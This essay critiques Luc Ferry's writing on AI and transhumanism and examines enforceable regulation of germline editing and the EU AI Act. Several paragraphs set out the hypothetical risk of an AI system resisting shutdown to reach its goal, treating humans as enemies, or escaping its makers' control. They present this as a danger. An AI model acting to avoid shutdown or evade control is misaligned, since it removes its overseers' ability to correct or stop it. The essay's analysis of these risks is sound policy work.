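In his 2023 article Ferry dismisses strong AI, the conscious kind, as "far-fetched". He had argued in the annex to the 2016 book that a machine might one day imitate a person so well that nobody could tell the difference, but that it would understand no more than a parrot understands what it says. He also argues that thought is more than the brain, since the law of gravity was true before Newton discovered it. That example shows that the law doesn't depend on anyone's brain, but it doesn't show that Newton's thinking took place outside his own brain.

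Governments have plenty to do whether or not Ferry is right about machine consciousness, beginning with the power of the technology companies. In 2016 he asked whether automation and platforms would bring growth without jobs, and how independent workers could get a proper social status. He also described how an insurer might learn of someone's illness because a friend had mentioned it on a social network. His answer to lost livelihoods was training, which makes education part of AI policy. On all these subjects, his questions are better than his answers.

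Ferry leaves out the possibility that people will lose control of a very capable system. This doesn't require consciousness either. A system that pursues a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, whether or not it feels fear, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Ferry's parrot comparison doesn't address this risk, since a machine that can do everything a person can do doesn't need an inner life to cause damage.

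Ferry knew a version of this argument in 2016. He quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that the creation of AI might be the last great event in human history, and explained it in Darwinian terms: intelligent machines would try to survive, would know that only humans could unplug them, and would treat us as enemies. He thought such warnings worth hearing. He also discussed the July 2015 open letter against "killer robots", weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill. Its signatories accepted that these robots might spare soldiers' lives, but feared that cheap copies would reach terrorists and dictators. Ferry demands argued reasons of this kind for a prohibition, but his conclusion on regulation contains no rule on AI, including autonomous weapons.

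Others in France have gone further. Laurent Alexandre, whose work on longevity Ferry often cites, says in the interview *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA* that we should not let AI improve itself without control or make decisions without our permission. These limits are still vague, but they concern what a system may do and would apply even if it felt nothing. Jourdin (2026), in *« Sans garde-fous, on va vers des risques majeurs »*, introduces a programme on the parliamentary television channel in which Laurence Devillers, a professor of AI at the Sorbonne, discusses whether AI could escape its makers' control.

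Ferry returned to the subject in a book published on 15 January 2025, according to the bookseller's listing. The publisher's summary links the superhuman AI that researchers expect to the fear that, as in *Frankenstein*, the creature will escape its creator. At least in the summary, the danger comes from what AI can do rather than what it feels, which is an advance on the 2023 article. The book's seven questions include "How to regulate?" and how to overcome fear by organising cooperation between people and AI. The summary gives no answers, and it doesn't indicate whether Ferry has changed his mind about conscious machines.

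The European Union adopted its AI Act the year before the book came out. A short web and news search found no statement by Ferry on that law or on calls to pause development of the most capable AI systems. It also found no column or interview from 2025 or 2026 in which he revised his view of strong AI.

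## Could such rules be enforced?

Ferry admits that the limits he wants would be hard to enforce. In the introduction to the Alianza Editorial edition of his 2016 book, he writes that research advances at unimaginable speed and almost silently, unnoticed by politicians and hardly noticed by the press, and that it escapes nearly all enforceable rules. The transhumanist movement also has research centres with almost unlimited money. In 2023 Ferry adds that the technology giants may be able to bypass national policy, and that laboratories worldwide will go on studying ageing with or without those companies.

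Ferry is most pessimistic in the conclusion of the Plon edition. He writes that a government must be strong as well as enlightened to make private interests respect its rules, and that national governments are losing that strength. If France banned germline modification or UberPop, nobody could stop either from continuing in less scrupulous countries just across the border. He also expects regulation to have few supporters, because free-marketeers will see it as a return to state socialism and religious opponents will find it too lax.

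Ignorant politicians can delay a good law, and once it passes, rich companies and open borders can defeat it. The wealth of the tech giants matters a great deal for AI but much less for embryo editing, which is hard to control because it is so easy to do. Reardon (2015), in *Chinese Scientists Genetically Modify Human Embryos*, quotes a scientist's worry that gene-editing tools are now simple enough for researchers anywhere to try anything. Some people modify themselves without a laboratory, and they are harder for a regulator to find than Google. Cayol and Gaillard (2022), in *Transhumanisme(s) & droit(s)*, a French research report, mention "body hackers" who have radio chips implanted in themselves.

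### The experiment of 2015

At the start of his 2016 book, Ferry uses a Chinese experiment to show how little control anyone has. On 18 April 2015, he writes, the team set out to repair or even improve the genomes of 83 human embryos. He asks whether the embryos were viable, whether anyone supervised the ethics of the work and what resulted, and says Chinese secrecy prevents anyone from knowing.

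In fact, the team published its results on 18 April, and anyone could read most of the answers there. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2015) explain in *CRISPR/Cas9-mediated gene editing in human tripronuclear zygotes* that they avoided normal embryos for ethical reasons. They used eggs that two sperm had fertilised. Clinics discard such eggs because they never develop normally.

The team used CRISPR-Cas9, a tool in which a guide molecule leads an enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA. The enzyme cuts the DNA, and the cell repairs the cut either by joining the ends, which often introduces errors, or by copying a matching stretch. The team targeted HBB, a gene whose faults cause the inherited blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and was not trying to improve an embryo. It supplied a piece of DNA for the cells to copy, with six harmless changes that served as markers.

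The tool worked badly. The enzyme cut the gene in 28 of the 54 embryos in which the team could read it. Only four of those 28 had clearly copied the supplied DNA, while seven had copied a similar gene nearby. The enzyme also cut DNA in the wrong places, including two where tests on laboratory cells had shown no damage. The edited embryos were also mosaics, meaning their cells carried different changes. A clinic that tested a few cells before implanting such an embryo could not know what the others contained, so the embryo testing that Ferry supports would not have made the procedure safe. Liang and colleagues concluded that clinical use might be premature.

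Ferry's figure of 83 seems to be slightly wrong. According to Science News' *Gene in human embryos altered by Chinese researchers*, the team injected 86 embryos and repaired or replaced the gene in 11, which matches the four and the seven. His claim that *Science* and *Nature* rejected the paper for ethical reasons is better supported. In a report on the website of the Center for Genetics and Society, the team's leader, Junjiu Huang, says that ethics was part of the reason. But Ferry leaves out that another journal, *Protein & Cell*, published the paper. The episode is poor evidence of secrecy, though it does show that two leading journals can't stop an experiment by refusing to publish it.

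Other laboratories were already editing human embryos. Reardon's source counted at least four such groups in China, and Phillips (2021) recalls in *Des bébés OGM pour tout le monde* that Britain's fertility regulator authorised such research in 2016. Laboratories in the United States, China and South Korea later collaborated on *Limitations of gene editing assessments in human preimplantation embryos* (Liang, Mikhalchenko and colleagues, 2023).

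None of this research was meant to produce a child. But in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from edited embryos. *Faisons l'homme* (2020), a document on a Protestant church website, describes the worldwide shock. Official Chinese guidelines already forbade such an experiment. A court sent He to prison for three years, and China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, but the twins will carry the changes all their lives.

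### The laws that already exist

Ferry was wrong to suggest in 2016 that binding rules hardly existed, at least for births from edited embryos. *Eliminate mitochondrial diseases by gene editing in germ-line cells and embryos*, a scientific commentary from June 2015, notes that many countries discouraged or banned the editing of nuclear DNA in human embryos. In France, Article 16-4 of the Civil Code has since 1994 forbidden anyone to alter genetic characteristics in order to modify a person's descendants, except for research on genetic disease. Yet in his conclusion Ferry treats a French ban on germline modification as hypothetical.

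The main international text is the Oviedo Convention of 1997, a treaty of the Council of Europe, which has many more members than the European Union. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of descendants. Doctors may therefore replace a faulty gene in the blood cells of a sick child, but not in an embryo. In 2023 Ferry recommended that doctors replace the gene behind a child's disease, but he didn't say whether he meant in the child or in the embryo.

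About thirty states have ratified the convention, including France in 2011. Germany, Britain and Belgium never signed it, and Sweden and the Netherlands signed without ratifying. A country that hasn't ratified can still have its own ban. German law punishes germline alteration, and British law lets clinics implant only embryos with unaltered DNA, except when they use a licensed technique to prevent mitochondrial disease. The convention's main weakness is enforcement. It leaves penalties to each state, and nobody can take a case to the European Court of Human Rights based on the convention alone.

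The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits "eugenic practices", in particular those aiming at the selection of persons. The Charter binds member states only when they apply EU law, and its official explanations give examples such as sterilisation campaigns and forced pregnancy, so one couple's private choice probably falls outside the ban. At a bioethics hearing in the Assemblée nationale, an opponent of embryo screening complained about a similar gap. French and international texts forbid the selection of persons, but doctors may screen embryos because an embryo is not yet legally a person.

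The EU's clinical trials regulation is much more precise. Article 90 forbids gene therapy trials that modify a subject's germline, as an earlier directive had done since 2001. Since a company needs trial data to get a medicine approved, the ban closes the normal route to market. EU law also bars patents on methods of modifying the human germline. These rules make the business unattractive without regulators having to catch individual doctors.

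France has loosened its research law since Ferry wrote. A 2021 act lets authorised scientists edit surplus embryos in the laboratory, provided nobody implants them. Births from edited embryos remain forbidden.

### A French couple goes abroad

Suppose both partners in a French couple have beta thalassaemia. Every embryo they conceive will inherit the disease, so doctors have no healthy one to select. A clinic abroad offers to edit an embryo, which is legal there.

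The French ban stops French hospitals from editing embryos, but a couple can still go abroad for it. When they come home with a baby, the authorities can't reverse the change, and it would be cruel to withhold papers or care from the child. They could try to punish the parents. French criminal law applies to citizens abroad for the gravest crimes, but for lesser offences it generally applies only if the foreign country punishes them too. Parliament has made an exception for reproductive cloning, so a French resident who takes part in it abroad can be tried in France. It could do the same for embryo editing. Prosecutors would then need proof, and few would want to jail parents who had tried to spare a child a disease.

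Under a common European ban, the couple could not go to Brussels or Madrid instead. The clinic could not open a branch or run a trial in the Union, and the law could also forbid agencies to advertise the trip. The journey would be longer and more expensive, so fewer couples would make it. An EU law would not cover London, but a Council of Europe treaty could if Britain ratified it. The Council of Europe therefore better fits Ferry's demand that rules cover at least the whole of Europe.

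Only a worldwide ban would leave the clinic nowhere to operate legally, and a single state could provide a place by refusing to join. Secret work would remain possible, as the He Jiankui case showed. But most couples would hesitate to trust an illegal clinic with their embryo, so a worldwide ban would probably prevent most of the births that a French ban would only move abroad. Preventing them would matter a good deal even if a few still happened, because every edited person may pass the change on.

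### The AI Act at the end of 2026

European law is easier to enforce against AI companies than against foreign clinics, because an AI company has to offer its product in Europe to reach customers there, while the couple travels abroad to the clinic.

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. In a study for Ifri, a French institute of international relations, de Roucy-Rochegonde (2025), in *Promesses artificielles ou régulation réelle*, explains that it sets duties according to risk:

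- It bans a few uses outright, such as the social scoring of citizens.
- High-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, need sound data, human oversight and an assessment before sale and during use.
- People must know when they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake.
- Makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate duties, including safety evaluations for models that could pose a systemic risk.

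The AI Act largely does not cover military AI or uses that are neither banned nor listed as high-risk. Ferry raised the subject of killer robots in 2016. Cayol and Gaillard describe a Samsung robot on the border between the two Koreas that can detect movement four kilometres away and fire without human intervention, and the Act would not restrict a European army that bought one.

Banned uses carry the heaviest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Breaches of the high-risk duties, and breaches by makers of general-purpose models, carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%. These percentages partly address Ferry's worry about companies richer than states, because the maximum fine rises with a company's turnover.

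The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models since August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine the makers of those models since August 2026. The high-risk duties were also due that month, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them in a simplification package called the Digital Omnibus. The new deadline would be December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, which would include a retinal chip that relied on AI. The package would also replace companies' duty to train their staff in AI with government encouragement to do so. *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution by 2035* (Barichella, 2026), a June 2026 study for the Jacques Delors Institute, gave that summer as the planned date of adoption. If the Union kept to that plan, the duties that matter most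 to job applicants and patients do not yet apply in December 2026.

Barichella also argues that lawmakers take too long to revise the Act's risk categories, and that the Act does too little about harms to society as a whole and relies too much on companies to assess themselves. De Roucy-Rochegonde reports a different complaint from Arthur Mensch, co-founder of the French AI company Mistral, who thinks heavy paperwork favours the largest companies because they can afford many lawyers. If he is right, a law meant to restrain the companies Ferry distrusts could protect them from competition.

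The Act does touch on loss of control over AI, a danger that Ferry's remarks on regulation leave out. The Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act, lists this among the risks that makers of the most powerful models should assess.

### Is a worldwide rule for AI possible?

The sociologist Dominique Boullier (2025) thinks they could not be enforced. In *Sommet IA*, written for the AI summit in Paris that February, he argues that Donald Trump has ended multilateralism and that world governance of AI will never exist. Governments never managed it for the internet or social networks either. He wants Europe to secede by building its own kind of AI, in which human experts check the meaning of what a system uses and produces. Public services would have to prefer these systems, and Europe would block systems that didn't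 comply.

This is plausible as a political forecast, but secession would harm Europe more than Boullier acknowledges. He expected language models built on statistics alone to stop improving, and they haven't. Barichella reports that American companies control 65% of Europe's cloud services, and that 65% of organisations in the EU say they can't stay competitive without some reliance on foreign suppliers. Blocking those suppliers now would therefore hurt Europe first.

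De Roucy-Rochegonde starts from the opposite premise, that rules for AI make sense only on a global scale because companies build and sell it across borders. But she describes a patchwork in which governments go "forum shopping", choosing whichever international body suits their interests. Even so, she finds more law than Ferry's talk of unscrupulous countries suggests. China has regulated recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI since 2021, and its rules on generative AI also apply to foreign companies that serve the Chinese public. The Council of Europe adopted a binding treaty on AI in May 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU have signed it, though signing does not mean they have ratified it, and neither China nor Russia is on her list of signatories.

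Barichella agrees with Boullier that a binding global framework is unlikely soon, and blames the rivalry between China and the United States. He would still work towards one, modelled on the body that polices the ban on chemical weapons. In the meantime, he recommends voluntary technical standards and agreements between regions. The United Nations has also created an international scientific panel on AI, much like the one Olivier Faure called for in Marseille. These modest steps would not force a reluctant government to do anything.

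Access to the European market gives the EU more leverage. The AI Act applies to any company that supplies AI in the Union, wherever it is based. De Roucy-Rochegonde explains that the EU's declared aim is a new "Brussels effect", in which foreign companies and governments adopt European rules. The EU's data protection law had this effect without a treaty, inspiring similar rules in Brazil, South Korea and even China. But she warns that the AI Act's influence will also depend on how the United States and China respond.

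The EU's power to forbid sales works only on companies that want European customers badly enough to comply, and a company may instead release a product late in Europe, or not at all. This power is weakest against a danger Ferry leaves out, that a laboratory in California or Shenzhen keeps a powerful model for its own use. The EU can't block that by forbidding sales, because the laboratory sells nothing in Europe.
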